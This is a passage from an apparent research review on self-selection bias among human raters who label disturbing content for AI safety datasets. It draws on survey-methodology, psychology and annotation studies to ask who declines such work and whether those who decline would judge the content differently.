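The best-known example is *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021), which compared three surveys with official counts of first Covid-19 vaccinations. By May 2021, a survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey of about 75,000 people was 14 points too high, and a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 was off by 4. For estimating the national rate in April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people would have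 been. Its margin of error was still tiny because the usual formula reflects only the number of responses. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a poll on the 2024 US presidential election, in which states with bigger samples had bigger errors.

Bradley and colleagues split the error into three parts:

error = correlation between taking part and the answer × √((N − n)/n) × standard deviation of the answers

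N is the size of the target population and n is the number who took part. In the self-harm example, the three parts are −0.179, 0.608 and 0.500, and their product is again −5.4 points. Inviting 1,000 raters with the same mix as the original 100 multiplies N and n by ten and leaves all three parts unchanged.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, replied for the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University, which ran the Facebook survey. They objected that the formula only covers estimating a single figure for a whole population, whereas they had designed the survey for other uses. They also pointed out that it ignores measurement error, such as people misreading a question. The first objection doesn't apply to a developer who wants to know whether most people would call a reply harmful, because that is a single figure for a population. The second does, because Oesterling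 and colleagues found raters who had misread their task. Some of the gap between a label and the target population's view may therefore come from mistakes by the raters who didn't decline.

### Borderline items

The error is largest for items on which people are evenly divided. In Bradley and colleagues' formula, the standard deviation of yes-or-no answers peaks at 0.50 for an even split and falls to 0.22 if only 5 per cent of the target population would call a reply harmful. With the same correlation and turnout, that reduces the error from 5.4 points to 2.4. The majority verdict is also less likely to change when the split is uneven, since a five-point drop would reverse a majority of 52 per cent but not one of 80.

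There may be a psychological reason too. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) suspect that a rater's own traits matter more when the content is ambiguous. They simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than the other half to call a tweet offensive, then trained models on pools with too few people from the first half. The models' scores on the yes-or-no answer hardly changed, but their probabilities drifted away from the share of people who found each tweet offensive, even for tweets that 40 to 60 per cent of people found offensive. A developer who checked only the yes-or-no answers could miss the problem. The simulation assumed that a rater's type shifts their judgments by a fixed amount, so it shows what a skewed pool would do, not how skewed real pools are.

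### Items that nobody labels

Declining can also leave an item with no label. If the developer offers a particularly distressing conversation to three raters, and each has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to read it, there is a 51 per cent chance that all three decline. For the self-harm item in the table, the chance is 2 per cent.

If the developer keeps the task open until three people have accepted, the conversation's three labels will come from the most willing raters. If the developer drops the conversation instead, the labels on the remaining items may be fair, but the dataset will have too few examples of the worst material for a model to learn from.

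*Active learning with biased non-response to label requests* (Robinson, Tax and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two effects of missing labels on a model. The model has less data to train on (the volume effect), and that data contains a different mix of items from the one the developer wanted (the imbalance effect). The paper studies active learning, in which software requests the labels expected to improve a model most. When people keep ignoring requests to label one kind of item, the model stays bad at it, and the software may keep requesting labels for it. Robinson and colleagues tested this in simulations and on data from an online shop, not on safety labels. A developer who used active learning to pick safety items could have the same problem, with raters receiving more and more of the content they least want to see.

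"Unsure" answers can disappear in a similar way. *Pluralis v0.1* gives its raters that option, which at least records their hesitation. Wang and colleagues also offered it but left those answers out when they compared groups' average scores. As with declining, leaving them out shifts the average if the unsure raters would have leaned one way when pressed.

### Missing at random and not at random

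Whether a developer can reduce the bias depends on why the judgments are missing. If both groups in the example were 73 per cent willing, the missing judgments would be a random sample of all the judgments. Statisticians call such judgments "missing completely at random". Robinson and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who receives items in random order and goes home before finishing them.

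"Missing at random" is a weaker condition. Sverchkov's US Bureau of Labor Statistics paper, *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse*, defines it as response not depending on the answer once certain known information about people is taken into account. The table fits this definition if the developer knows which raters are troubled, because 40 per cent of troubled raters stay whether or not they would say "harmful". The 16 who stay are therefore a fair sample of all 40, and the developer can recover the true 52 per cent by weighting each group back to its original size.

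If the developer doesn't know who is troubled, the same judgments are missing not at random. The developer has one pool of 100 people in which those who would say "harmful" are less likely to answer, and nothing on record explains why. Age or education might help if it correlated with being troubled, but otherwise the developer has no groups to restore to their original shares of the pool.

Knowing which group each rater belongs to may not be enough to correct the label either. Of the 40 troubled raters, 28 would say "harmful" and 12 would not. Suppose the item upsets those 28 the most, and only a quarter of them accept it, compared with three quarters of the 12. Then 7 of the 28 and 9 of the 12 label the item, for a total of 16 troubled raters, as before. But only 43.8 per cent of those 16 say "harmful", whereas 70 per cent of all 40 would. Among everyone who labels the item, 40.8 per cent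 say "harmful", and weighting the groups by their original sizes raises that only to 41.5 per cent.

Sverchkov notes that most methods of adjusting surveys assume that data is missing at random, although the assumption often fails in practice. A developer can't detect the failure from records of who labeled the item and who declined, because those records are the same in the original example and in this harsher one. In both, 57 untroubled and 16 troubled raters label the item, and 24 troubled raters decline. About 17 of those 24 would have called the reply harmful in the original example, compared with 21 in the harsher one. A developer could find that out only by getting judgments from people who had declined to give them.

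## Who declines disturbing work

A developer who can't get judgments from raters who decline could still try to find out what sort of people they are. Little is known about who declines safety work, because neither Ganguli and colleagues nor Markov and colleagues reported how many people skipped items or opted out, or who they were. The most direct evidence is one set of interviews. The rest comes from survey research and psychology, where researchers have measured who declines explicit films, accounts of assault and questions about sex.

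### A change of staff on one team

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI for harmful output or worked closely with those who did. One of them, P3, was a 27-year-old woman on a ten-person team at an e-commerce technology company. When she joined, most of the red teamers were men, and some of the work involved AI-generated pornography. The man who had introduced her to the job had already resigned and said that looking at the images had affected his sex life. A manager also thought the work was bad for men's health. Men who were uncomfortable with the work left or moved to other duties. Managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to quit, and women gradually took over all of the work.

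The men in this account declined, one of them by resigning. It is much less clear that the women agreed, since P3 said that any women on the red team would end up doing this work. A developer who looked only at the labels would see that women had judged the pornography and might conclude that women mind it less, when managers had stopped giving it to men. Ren and colleagues also found teams made up of people with little authority in the company, including one of four part-time interns.

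This is one person's account of one workplace, partly second-hand, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women. A developer can't use it to estimate how often men or women decline sexual content, but it is a good reason not to infer raters' preferences from who ends up doing the work.

### An optional block of questions about sex

Researchers usually know nothing about the people who decline to take part in a study. A long-running survey avoids this problem because participants have already answered many other questions by the time they refuse something. Roath, Chen and Kolacz (2023) used such a survey in *Predictors of Participation for Sexuality Items in a U.S. Population-Based Online Survey*. The participants came from a panel that the research organisation NORC had built to represent about 97 per cent of US households, and they had joined a study of mental health and past adversity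 in the summer of 2020. They knew that some questions would be sensitive but not that any would be about sex. In the fourth round, that winter, they could choose whether to answer an extra block of questions about their sexual experience, sexual function and specific body parts.

Of the 476 people who made the choice, 69 per cent accepted. Younger people, people with degrees and people on high incomes accepted somewhat more often. Gender, race and relationship status made no significant difference. Among people with a history of sexual abuse or assault, 77.2 per cent accepted, compared with 65.6 per cent of everyone else. When Roath and colleagues weighted the sample to match the US population, the gap stayed about the same, at 78.1 against 66.3 per cent, and abuse history became the only statistically significant predictor.

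After weighting, people with a history of abuse were 1.18 times as likely to accept disturbing work as people without one. People with a degree were also 1.18 times as likely to accept it as people who had never been to college. Only the first ratio was statistically significant (p = 0.04, compared with p = 0.13 for the second), but the sample is too small to conclude with any confidence that a history of abuse matters and education doesn't.

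An analysis of only the answers to the extra questions would have slightly over-represented survivors of abuse or assault. In the unweighted data, 28.6 per cent of all participants had a history of abuse or assault. Judging by the acceptance rates, the figure was about 32 per cent among those who took the extra questions and 21 per cent among those who declined.

Many task designers would probably have guessed the opposite. Roath and colleagues mention older research suggesting that people who have been through abuse may want to report it or to monitor their own responses. They also cite an Australian postal survey from the 1990s in which people with such a history were again more likely to take part. But a survey gives survivors a private place to say what happened to them, while a rater who opens the self-harm item reads about a stranger and isn't asked about their own life. The wish to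 be heard might therefore make survivors more likely to answer a survey without making them more likely to do the labelling task.

The survey also suggests that people overestimate their own willingness. In a Canadian study that Roath and colleagues discuss, about 98 per cent of both men and women said they would hypothetically be willing to take part in an online survey about sex. Differences between the samples may explain part of the drop from 98 to 69 per cent. Prolific's filter also asks a hypothetical question, because people answer it before seeing any particular study, so some of those who say yes will presumably back out when a real task appears.

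### Explicit images and films

Psychologists who study sexual arousal have worried about volunteer bias for decades, and their experiments come closer to labelling because participants have to look at something. Wolchik, Braver and Jensen (1985), in *Volunteer bias in erotica research*, started with 748 undergraduates who had signed up for an experiment on sexuality and personality. After some questionnaires, each student read a description of one of six further experiments and said whether they wanted to volunteer. The mildest involved only watching a sexual film, another also had students rate their own arousal, and the other four added physical measurements, ranging from forehead temperature to a device on the genitals.

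Students volunteered less often only when they would have had to undress. Men volunteered more often than women. Volunteers of both sexes had more sexual experience, had seen more erotic material and worried less about their sexual performance than students who declined. These differences were the same for women at every level of intrusiveness and changed only a little for men. Volunteers therefore had more sexual experience than decliners even when the experiment only involved watching a film, and Wolchik and colleagues warned against generalising even from studies that show a film and measure nothing physical. Their figures probably understate the differences, because every student had already volunteered for an experiment on sexuality, and those most put off by the subject would have stayed away.

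In *The effect of stimulus content on volunteering for sexual interest research*, Gaither, Sellbom and Meier (2003) used questionnaires to ask 206 male and 358 female students whether they would volunteer to view and rate five kinds of image: nude men, nude women, heterosexual sex, sex between men and sex between women. Men and women differed in which kinds they were willing to see. For every kind, volunteers scored higher than non-volunteers on sensation seeking, a taste for new and intense experiences, and on self-monitoring, people's habit of adjusting their behaviour to suit the people around them. Other traits differed less consistently between the two groups.

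If raters choose in the same way, a dataset that covers many kinds of harm, such as sexual images and self-harm, will be missing somewhat different raters for each kind. A single figure for how many raters declined wouldn't show these differences.

How a study is advertised also affects who volunteers. Roath and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who volunteered for studies advertised as being about sex differed from those who volunteered for other studies. They therefore didn't mention their own sex questions until people had joined. A task designer who did the same would break the rules on warnings that platforms such as Prolific now enforce.

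These experiments are a loose guide to safety work. Some students may have expected to enjoy the films, while few raters expect to enjoy a conversation about self-harm. The participants were students, and erotic material took some effort to find in 1985, so having seen a lot of it meant something different then. Sensation seeking seems the trait most likely to matter in safety work too, because a taste for intense experiences could plausibly draw people to violent or frightening material. Finding out whether people who have seen a lot of such material also judge it more leniently requires evidence about their judgments, not about who volunteers.

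The three sources give different results on gender. Women took over the work with pornography on P3's team, men were more willing in Wolchik and colleagues' experiment, and Roath and colleagues found no significant difference. A developer shouldn't assume that willing raters will be mostly men or mostly women.

### Telling people the topic in advance

Another way to look for self-selection is to tell only one of two groups what a study is about and compare who takes part. Rosenthal and Freyd (2018), in *Sexual Violence on Campus*, did this at a large public university in the north-western United States to find out whether surveys of sexual assault exaggerate the problem by attracting victims. They pointed out that the surveys could equally deter victims, since avoiding reminders is a common symptom of trauma.

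For the first sample, the researchers emailed 4,000 randomly chosen undergraduates with some information about the topic and the offer of a $15 gift card. The second sample came from a pool of psychology and linguistics students who take part in research for course credit. Studies in that pool have deliberately meaningless names, such as breeds of dog, so students sign up without knowing the topic. They learn it from the consent form and can still leave then without losing credit for the time.

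Rosenthal and Freyd compared the women in each sample who had passed attention checks. Of the 505 women who had signed up by email, 27 per cent reported sexual contact without consent. Of the 145 who had signed up blind, 26.2 per cent did. The rates of penetration without consent were 13.1 and 9.7 per cent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They also drew on an earlier analysis by Freyd of a survey at 27 American universities. Response rates ranged from 9.2 to 63.2 per cent and were unrelated to the share of women who reported penetration without consent. If victims were unusually eager or reluctant to respond, that share should have been different at universities with low response rates.

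Rosenthal and Freyd conclude that such surveys aren't biased in either direction, but their samples are too small to support that. With 505 women in one group and 145 in the other, the true difference could be as large as about eight percentage points either way. In Roath and colleagues' survey, the share of survivors was only about three points higher among those who accepted the sex questions, and Rosenthal and Freyd's comparison was too small to detect a difference of that size. Half of the women who signed up blind were also in their first year, compared with a quarter of the others, so they had had less time at university in which something could happen to them. When Rosenthal and Freyd looked only at first- and second-year students, the rates were again almost the same.

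Anderson, Carstens Namie and colleagues (2021) got a different result with a blunter description in *Study Title-Based Framing Effects on Reports of Sexual Violence Factors*. They note that Rosenthal and Freyd's email had mentioned "sexual and interpersonal experiences, mental health, and other events", which is much milder than a notice about rape. They had 782 students at a Midwestern university choose one of four studies, titled "Questionnaires about Alcohol", "Questionnaires about Crime", "Questionnaires about Health" and "Questionnaires about Sexual Assault". All four used the same questionnaires.

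The sexual assault title was the least popular, chosen by 174 students. That was 22 per cent, close to the 25 per cent an even split would have given. Of those students, 33.9 per cent reported having been raped, compared with 21.1 per cent of students who chose another title. The figures for sexual abuse in childhood were 33.6 and 18.5 per cent.

This looks like strong evidence that survivors seek the subject out, and it fits what Roath and colleagues found, but the title may also have changed the answers. A student who has just clicked on the words "sexual assault" may remember an incident that wouldn't come to mind in a survey about health, or be more willing to report one. Anderson and colleagues had expected an effect on memory and say that they can't separate it from self-selection. To do that, they would have had to assign the titles at random, which would have removed the students'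 choice.

The same students showed no differences in attitudes, including how far they accepted common myths about rape. So even if the title attracted more survivors, it didn't attract people with noticeably different views on the subject. A task designer who found that survivors were over-represented among raters couldn't conclude from that alone that the labels were biased.

Anderson and colleagues' students chose from a list of titles, much as people do on a rating platform. In *Who Signs Up for Singlehood and Romantic Relationship Studies?*, Hoan, Park and MacDonald (2025) used a real platform, Prolific. They posted short surveys, some titled "Study on People's Lifestyles" and others with titles that mentioned singlehood or romantic relationships. All of them paid £9 an hour. They posted one version at a time, at different hours of the day, so that no one could choose between them directly.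 They compared the people who signed up for each version on measures including age, education, personality, loneliness and satisfaction with life.

The first round, with 1,595 people, produced a few small differences, but none reappeared in the second round, which had 2,777. Hoan and colleagues suggest that people may not care much about the subject of a paid survey that takes a few minutes, whereas a long interview or a laboratory visit makes them think about whether they are interested. They also acknowledge that their change to the title may have been too small, and that some participants may not have read it closely.

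This comparison is only partly reassuring about disturbing work. Being single can be a sensitive subject, but few people would find a survey about it very upsetting. The postings didn't warn of upsetting material, so nobody had that reason to stay away. Everyone in both rounds was already on Prolific, so the comparison couldn't show differences between people who join such a platform and people who never do.

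### Do warnings drive vulnerable people away?

The task designers who left filters off to keep sensitive raters assumed that these raters would leave if they could. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption, mostly as part of the debate over trigger warnings at universities.

Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, combined the published experiments. Warnings made people more anxious beforehand and had no effect on how they felt after seeing the material. They either made no difference to whether people went on to look or, in certain circumstances, made people more likely to. One explanation for the increase is a "forbidden fruit" effect, in which the warning makes the material more tempting. According to *Caution*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, only five of the 12 studies in the analysis measured avoidance,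 but none of this suggests that warnings make most people avoid the material.

Most people also look at disturbing material when they have to uncover it first. Instagram blurs some graphic images and puts a warning over them. In two studies of these screens, *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* found that 80 to 85 per cent of participants said they would want to uncover such an image or did so when they had the chance. People with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely to leave the image covered.

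In *To look or not to look*, Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024) showed people a series of images, which is closer to a labelling job than a single image is. About 85 per cent uncovered the first image, but only 52.7 per cent uncovered every one. In *Beyond the blur*, a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, most participants, including more vulnerable ones, also uncovered the first screen, and many kept uncovering later ones. If raters behaved like the people in the 2024 study, nearly half would skip at least one item, but a designer who checked only the first item would estimate that about 15 per cent would.

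Press reports describe similar findings in later work by Bridgland. According to California Insider's *'Trigger Warnings' Don't Deter People From Clicking Through*, 90 per cent of participants who saw warnings on social media viewed the content anyway, mostly out of curiosity. Bridgland told The Independent that vulnerable groups weren't avoiding such content more than other people.

Curiosity may explain less of people's choices in a labelling task than it does with blurred pictures. Bridgland thinks people want to look at a blurred picture because they know something is there but not what it is. A rater who has read in a good task description that the next item is a message from someone who is hurting themselves has less left to find out, and may decide for other reasons.

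In *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* (2021), Kimble, Flack and colleagues report the experiment that most resembles a fair offer of other work. They gave 319 students at four American universities a passage from Toni Morrison's novel *The Bluest Eye* that describes physical and sexual assault. Just before starting, the students read a note saying that they could switch, without penalty, to a passage of the same length from the same book that contained nothing people would generally find triggering. The alternative was already in the envelope, and the responses were anonymous.

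Only 14 students switched to the other passage. Few of them mentioned distress, and the reason they gave most often was that the other passage seemed more interesting. Of the 130 students who had themselves experienced an assault, 126 (97 per cent) read the assigned passage, compared with 95 per cent of the other students. Of the 42 whose questionnaire scores suggested post-traumatic stress disorder, 41 read it.

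The students with probable post-traumatic stress disorder were just as willing to read the material as the others, even though they reported more distress immediately afterward and again two days and two weeks later. If real raters behaved like these students, the gap in willingness that biased the label in the worked example would nearly vanish, and most of the bias would disappear with it.

There are several reasons not to expect that. All the students had signed a consent form that mentioned the assault, so anyone determined to avoid the subject could have stayed away earlier. A researcher in the room had handed them a particular passage, and Kimble and colleagues suspect that some read it because they felt they were supposed to. The passage wasn't very graphic, and skimming a page is easier than half-watching a film. Nobody reliably checked whether the students had taken in what they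 read, so some of the 97 per cent may have turned the pages without reading them.

All of these studies also define vulnerability by symptoms or past trauma, which is different from being troubled by a particular item. A parent with no history of trauma may refuse to read about child abuse, and someone with strong religious views may refuse pornography. A warning could lead both to decline without changing the share of raters with post-traumatic stress disorder. The research gives good grounds for doubting that trauma survivors are the ones who decline, but it doesn't establish whether the people who do, perhaps 5 per cent in one setting and 20 per cent in another, have something else in common.

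### Pay and other work

The students in most of these experiments earned course credit, and nobody's rent depended on what they chose. Raters do the work for money and often have other tasks they could be doing. A simple rule describes the choice. A rater takes the disturbing task if

pay for the disturbing task − what the rater would want for putting up with it > pay for the best alternative

Suppose that ordinary tasks pay $15 an hour and a disturbing one pays the same. Only people who prefer the disturbing task should take it, perhaps out of curiosity or because they think the work is important. If the disturbing task pays $20, it also attracts everyone who would put up with the material for less than an extra $5. If there is no other work, the alternative pays nothing, and the rule predicts that anyone who would put up with the material for less than the full hourly rate will accept.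 The pool of raters would be quite different in each case, even if people felt the same way about the material.

The rule is a simplification, and Kimble and colleagues' students didn't follow it closely. Nearly all of them kept the upsetting passage when they could freely switch to an easier one. But the rule helps explain why higher pay can reduce one selection bias but introduce another. Rosenthal and Freyd expect a larger reward to attract more people with no particular interest in the topic, which would make the pool less unusual. Hoan and colleagues think payment may be one reason their titles made no difference. But $5 is worth more to someone who is short of money, so a higher rate might replace curious people with poor people, who may also judge the content differently from the target population.

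People should find it easier to decline a task when they have other work to go to. MTurk workers can choose from a long list of tasks, and the share who told Huang and colleagues that offensive content would stop them completing one was about five times the share of students who switched passages in Kimble and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough, because the workers described what they would do in general, while the students made one actual choice. But it fits the idea that people are more willing to decline a task on a website than one given by a researcher in the same room.

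P3's team had no list of tasks to choose from, so a man who disliked the pornography had to either resign or persuade a manager to move him. In a workplace like that, the raters who get away from the material will tend to be those who can find another job or whose manager takes their objections seriously, and they may not be the people who find it hardest to bear. Those who stay may include many who would have declined on Prolific. This could benefit the labels by keeping more of the reluctant raters' judgments in the data, but it does so by making it hard for them to refuse.

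People's willingness to do disturbing work can also change over time. Kimble and colleagues' students read one passage in a session of about 40 minutes. Their distress averaged a little over 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 straight afterwards, and below 3 two days later. A full-time rater wouldn't have two days between items. Someone who accepts the first disturbing item out of curiosity may want to stop by the hundredth, and P3's colleague resigned because of work he had already been doing. The traits that lead people to start therefore poorly predict who will still be labelling after three months. By then, sensation seekers may be bored, and people who thought they could cope may have found that they can't.

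## Whether those who decline would judge differently from those who stay

Losing raters biases a label only if the people who leave would have judged the content differently. The worked example assumed that raters troubled by the self-harm item would also judge it more severely, and the bias depended on that assumption. Researchers can't check the assumption directly, because a rater who declines an item leaves no judgment of it. They can only study people who took part and test whether those with a likely reason to decline judge more severely than the rest.

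### Raters of the same conversations

Most safety datasets have a few ratings per item, so two raters may seem to differ only because they saw different items. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *DICES Dataset* by having 123 people in the United States all rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe replies. For each conversation, raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches. A single "yes" counted as a judgment that the conversation was unsafe.

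Papers that use this dataset report different numbers of raters. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of the 123 for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) dropped only the 11 who disagreed with the majority more than 80 per cent of the time, which left 112. Either rule could remove people who found the material unpleasant and stopped reading it. The second could also remove someone who sincerely thought nearly every reply was unsafe.

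Just over 60 per cent of the 104 raters' ratings were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure". Individuals differed a great deal. Movva and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.51 between each person's ratings and the average of all 112, where 1 would be a perfect match. But when they split the raters into two random halves, the halves' averages correlated at 0.95. A developer who lost half of such a large pool at random would therefore get almost the same ranking of conversations from safest to least safe. The loss would matter if the raters who left had something in common that affected their judgments.

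Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, looked for such patterns in age, gender and race. For each group of raters, they divided the agreement among its members by the agreement between its members and everyone else. A score of 1 means group membership makes no difference, and a score below 1 means members agree more with outsiders than with one another. Neither age nor gender had a significant effect alone. Latine raters scored 1.14, and some combinations of race and gender were further from 1, including White men at 1.26, White women at 0.75 and Asian women at 0.54. Of these scores, only the one for White men, based on only nine raters, was still significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

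This index measures agreement, not severity, since a group can agree closely whether its members are all strict or all lenient. The White men were lenient, choosing "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for all raters. If everyone else declined, the remaining pool would produce fewer "unsafe" labels, but the survey and psychology studies of who declines give no reason to expect that White men are the ones who stay.

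Race and gender also leave most of the variation unexplained. Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to rate the same conversations as the human raters, then measured how closely each rater agreed with it. The standard deviation of those correlations was 0.107 across all raters. Within groups of the same race and gender, it ranged from 0.075 to 0.132, so knowing a rater's group often didn't help predict how closely they would agree with the model.

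A rater may also be strict about one kind of harm and lenient about another. Compared with GPT-4, the raters as a group were strict about advice and lenient about prejudice. Most raters labeled 27 conversations "unsafe" that GPT-4 labeled "safe". In 17 of those, the user had asked for advice, for instance on a medical or legal matter, and the chatbot had given an innocuous answer. Most raters labeled another 21 conversations "safe" that GPT-4 labeled "unsafe". Fifteen of those involved a stereotype the raters didn't mind or a chatbot that responded neutrally to a hateful remark. A person who avoids hate speech because they find it intolerable could therefore be relaxed about first-aid advice in the self-harm item.

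### Images and hate speech

Studies with larger pools do find that some groups rate more severely than others. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) analysed ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images by the 637 people whom Wang and colleagues also studied. The sample was spread roughly evenly across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Rastogi and colleagues express each difference as the probability that someone from one group gives a higher harm score than someone from another, so 0.5 means no difference. When raters said how harmful they personally found an image, the probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest generation compared with the oldest. When raters estimated how harmful others would find the image, the figures for women and Black raters fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

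These gaps are much smaller than the one in the worked example, where 70 per cent of troubled raters and 40 per cent of the others called the reply harmful. That gap is 0.65 on the same measure, with ties counted as half. A figure of 0.57 corresponds to a gap of 14 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, which would reduce the bias in the example from 5.4 points to 2.5. Even a 2.5-point bias assumes that one ethnic group is less than half as willing as another to label the item, but Roath and colleagues found no significant difference in willingness by race.

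The figures may also overstate the differences on ordinary content, because Rastogi and colleagues favored images on which earlier raters had disagreed. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. Wang and colleagues tested whether the gender gap arose because women were reacting to images of women. When they removed the 350 images that were sexual or about gender, the gap hardly changed.

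Raters in this study saw each image's text prompt first, then chose whether to view the image or skip it. Anyone who expected an image to upset them could therefore skip it, and the data would lack their rating. A researcher could test fairly directly whether raters who decline judge differently by counting how many images each rater skipped and checking whether the frequent skippers gave higher harm scores to the images they did view.

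A rater might be more severe when the content attacks people like them. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, tested this with about 136,000 labels by 8,472 MTurk workers, from a dataset that records whom each post was about. They compared each of 29 groups of raters, such as seniors or Mormons, with the other raters who had labelled the same posts about that group. Ten groups were significantly more severe than the other raters about hate directed at their own group, six were significantly less severe, and 13 did not differ significantly. Most of the differences were mild. When a group and the other raters disagreed, usually no more than about 63 per cent of the disagreements went in the same direction.

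Some differences were much larger. When transgender women disagreed with other raters about posts targeting gay people, they gave the harsher label 96 per cent of the time. But they disagreed in only 16 per cent of comparisons, so losing every transgender woman from a large pool would change few labels. On a panel of three, though, one person's absence can change the majority label.

The studies' findings on age conflict. In Giorgi and colleagues' data, teenagers and young adults generally labelled less content as hateful than middle-aged and older people did. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) found young adults more likely to call a comment toxic. Rastogi and colleagues found almost no effect of age on severity. Prabhakaran and colleagues, who measured agreement, found no significant effect of age in the chatbot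 ratings but did find one in a second dataset, of social media posts rated for offensiveness. In that dataset, raters aged 18 to 30 agreed slightly more with one another than with everyone else, and raters aged 30 to 50 agreed less with one another than with everyone else. A developer who knew that older raters were declining therefore could not tell from these studies which way the labels had shifted.

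### Harassment and lived experience

Age and race are only rough stand-ins for the reasons people decline. Someone who has been a target of abuse has a more obvious reason to avoid reading it. Kumar and colleagues asked 17,280 MTurk workers to each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan, and to report their own experience of online harassment. The advertisement mentioned only "a survey about content online", so it gave people little reason to stay away.

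People who had been harassed were more likely to call a comment toxic. So were people who identified as LGBTQ+, whose odds of doing so were 1.64 times those of other raters with otherwise similar answers. If another rater had an even chance of calling a comment toxic, an LGBTQ+ rater's chance would be about 62 per cent. But people who regularly saw others being targeted were less likely to call a comment toxic, with odds 0.78 times those of other raters, which would turn an even chance into about 44 per cent.

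Targets and bystanders therefore tended to judge in opposite ways. The evidence on willingness doesn't support the idea that people who have been harassed decline more often than others, which would remove some of the most severe raters. In Roath and colleagues' survey, survivors of abuse or assault were slightly more willing than others to answer sensitive questions, and in Kimble and colleagues' study, students who had been assaulted read the upsetting passage as often as other students did. If people who have been harassed behave the same way, they will be fairly represented among raters or over-represented, in which case the labels may be too severe.

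A recent experiment casts some doubt on the link between experience and severity as well. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 104 people on Prolific to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality. Half had direct experience of their topic, such as having migrated or belonging to a religious minority. These raters said the posts felt more relevant to their lives, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from the other half's (p = 0.61).

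A conversation beforehand did raise the ratings. Before rating the posts, some raters read a short story about a public dispute and answered a chatbot's questions about their own connection to the subject. Their average rating was 3.12 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.78 for people who went straight to rating. The share of "clearly harmful" ratings rose from 9.5 to 17.3 per cent. The increase appeared both among people recruited for their experience and among people recruited because they lacked it, and it was larger in the second group.

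Munir and colleagues conclude that experience affects a judgment when something brings it to mind. They acknowledge that the raters may instead have guessed what the researchers wanted. But they point out that raters who had the conversation agreed with one another less than the others, whereas people trying to please a researcher should have agreed more. With 52 people on each side, the comparison could also have missed a modest difference between those with and without experience. The posts were deliberately mild on the surface, with no slurs or threats. A message from someone who is hurting themselves would probably remind a rater of their own past without a chatbot's help, so experience could matter more for the self-harm item than it did for these posts.

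### Disgust and moral attitudes

Disgust seems an obvious reason both to avoid an image and to condemn it. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort their raters' written comments by moral concern, using a theory whose categories include care for others, equality and purity, the one most closely tied to disgust. Comments about purity went with higher harm scores (a regression coefficient of 0.85), as did comments about care (0.79) and equality (0.76).

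This evidence is weaker than it looks because raters commented on only 16.8 per cent of the images they rated, and a third of the raters never commented at all. A comment usually explains the score beside it, so it isn't surprising that someone who has just called an image harmful gives a moral reason. To show that easily disgusted people rate images more severely, researchers would have to measure how easily each rater is disgusted before showing them any images.

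The same comments also show that people can be disturbed by something without judging it harmful. Raters mentioned fear 233 times and disgust 13 times. Nearly half of the mentions of fear concerned violent content, but the next largest share concerned images that raters had marked as not harmful. Some of these images were just odd, with distorted faces or misplaced limbs. A person might skip such images because they are unpleasant, but still rate them as harmless if they had to rate them.

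That gap is probably wider for chatbot replies than for images. With an image, raters judge the same thing that upsets them. In the self-harm item, the user's message is upsetting, but the label applies to the reply. The instructions for the 350 chatbot conversations likewise told raters to judge only the chatbot's last message. A rater who can't bear to read about self-harm may still agree with other raters about whether first-aid advice is a good reply.

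Raters' moral attitudes and personality correlate with how severely they judge content, though not always in the direction one might expect. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) had 109 MTurk workers fill in questionnaires and label tweets sent to women in public life, some of them misogynistic. Workers who scored high on moral integrity, the wish to act consistently with one's principles, labelled more of the tweets as hate speech (a correlation of 0.57). So did workers who scored high on benevolent sexism, the view that women need men's protection (0.48). More agreeable and more conscientious workers labelled fewer (−0.44 and −0.43). In the first round, left-leaning workers labelled 28.9 per cent of tweets as hateful, and right-leaning workers 41.5 per cent.

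Carelessness may explain part of this. Workers chose between "hate speech" and "not hate speech" in the first round, and between five types of hate speech and "not hate speech" in the second, so someone clicking at random in the second round would pick a type of hate speech five times out of six. The share of hate labels rose from about 36 per cent in the first round to about 59 per cent in the second, although the tweets came from the same set. Traits associated with more hate labels also tended to be associated with less agreement with experts. Some of the apparently severe workers may not have been reading closely, and the longer list of options may also have led careful workers to label more tweets as hate.

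Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other MTurk workers, and one of them described both leaving tasks and judging severely, the combination that the bias requires. P-6, a man in his sixties with more than four years on the platform, said that tasks had to fit his values or he would "sign out of them and go on something else". When a tweet was borderline, he preferred to "err on the side of caution", which for him meant calling it hate speech. If he left a task that he found offensive, that task would lose a severe rater. He thought his standing on the platform gave him the freedom to work this way.

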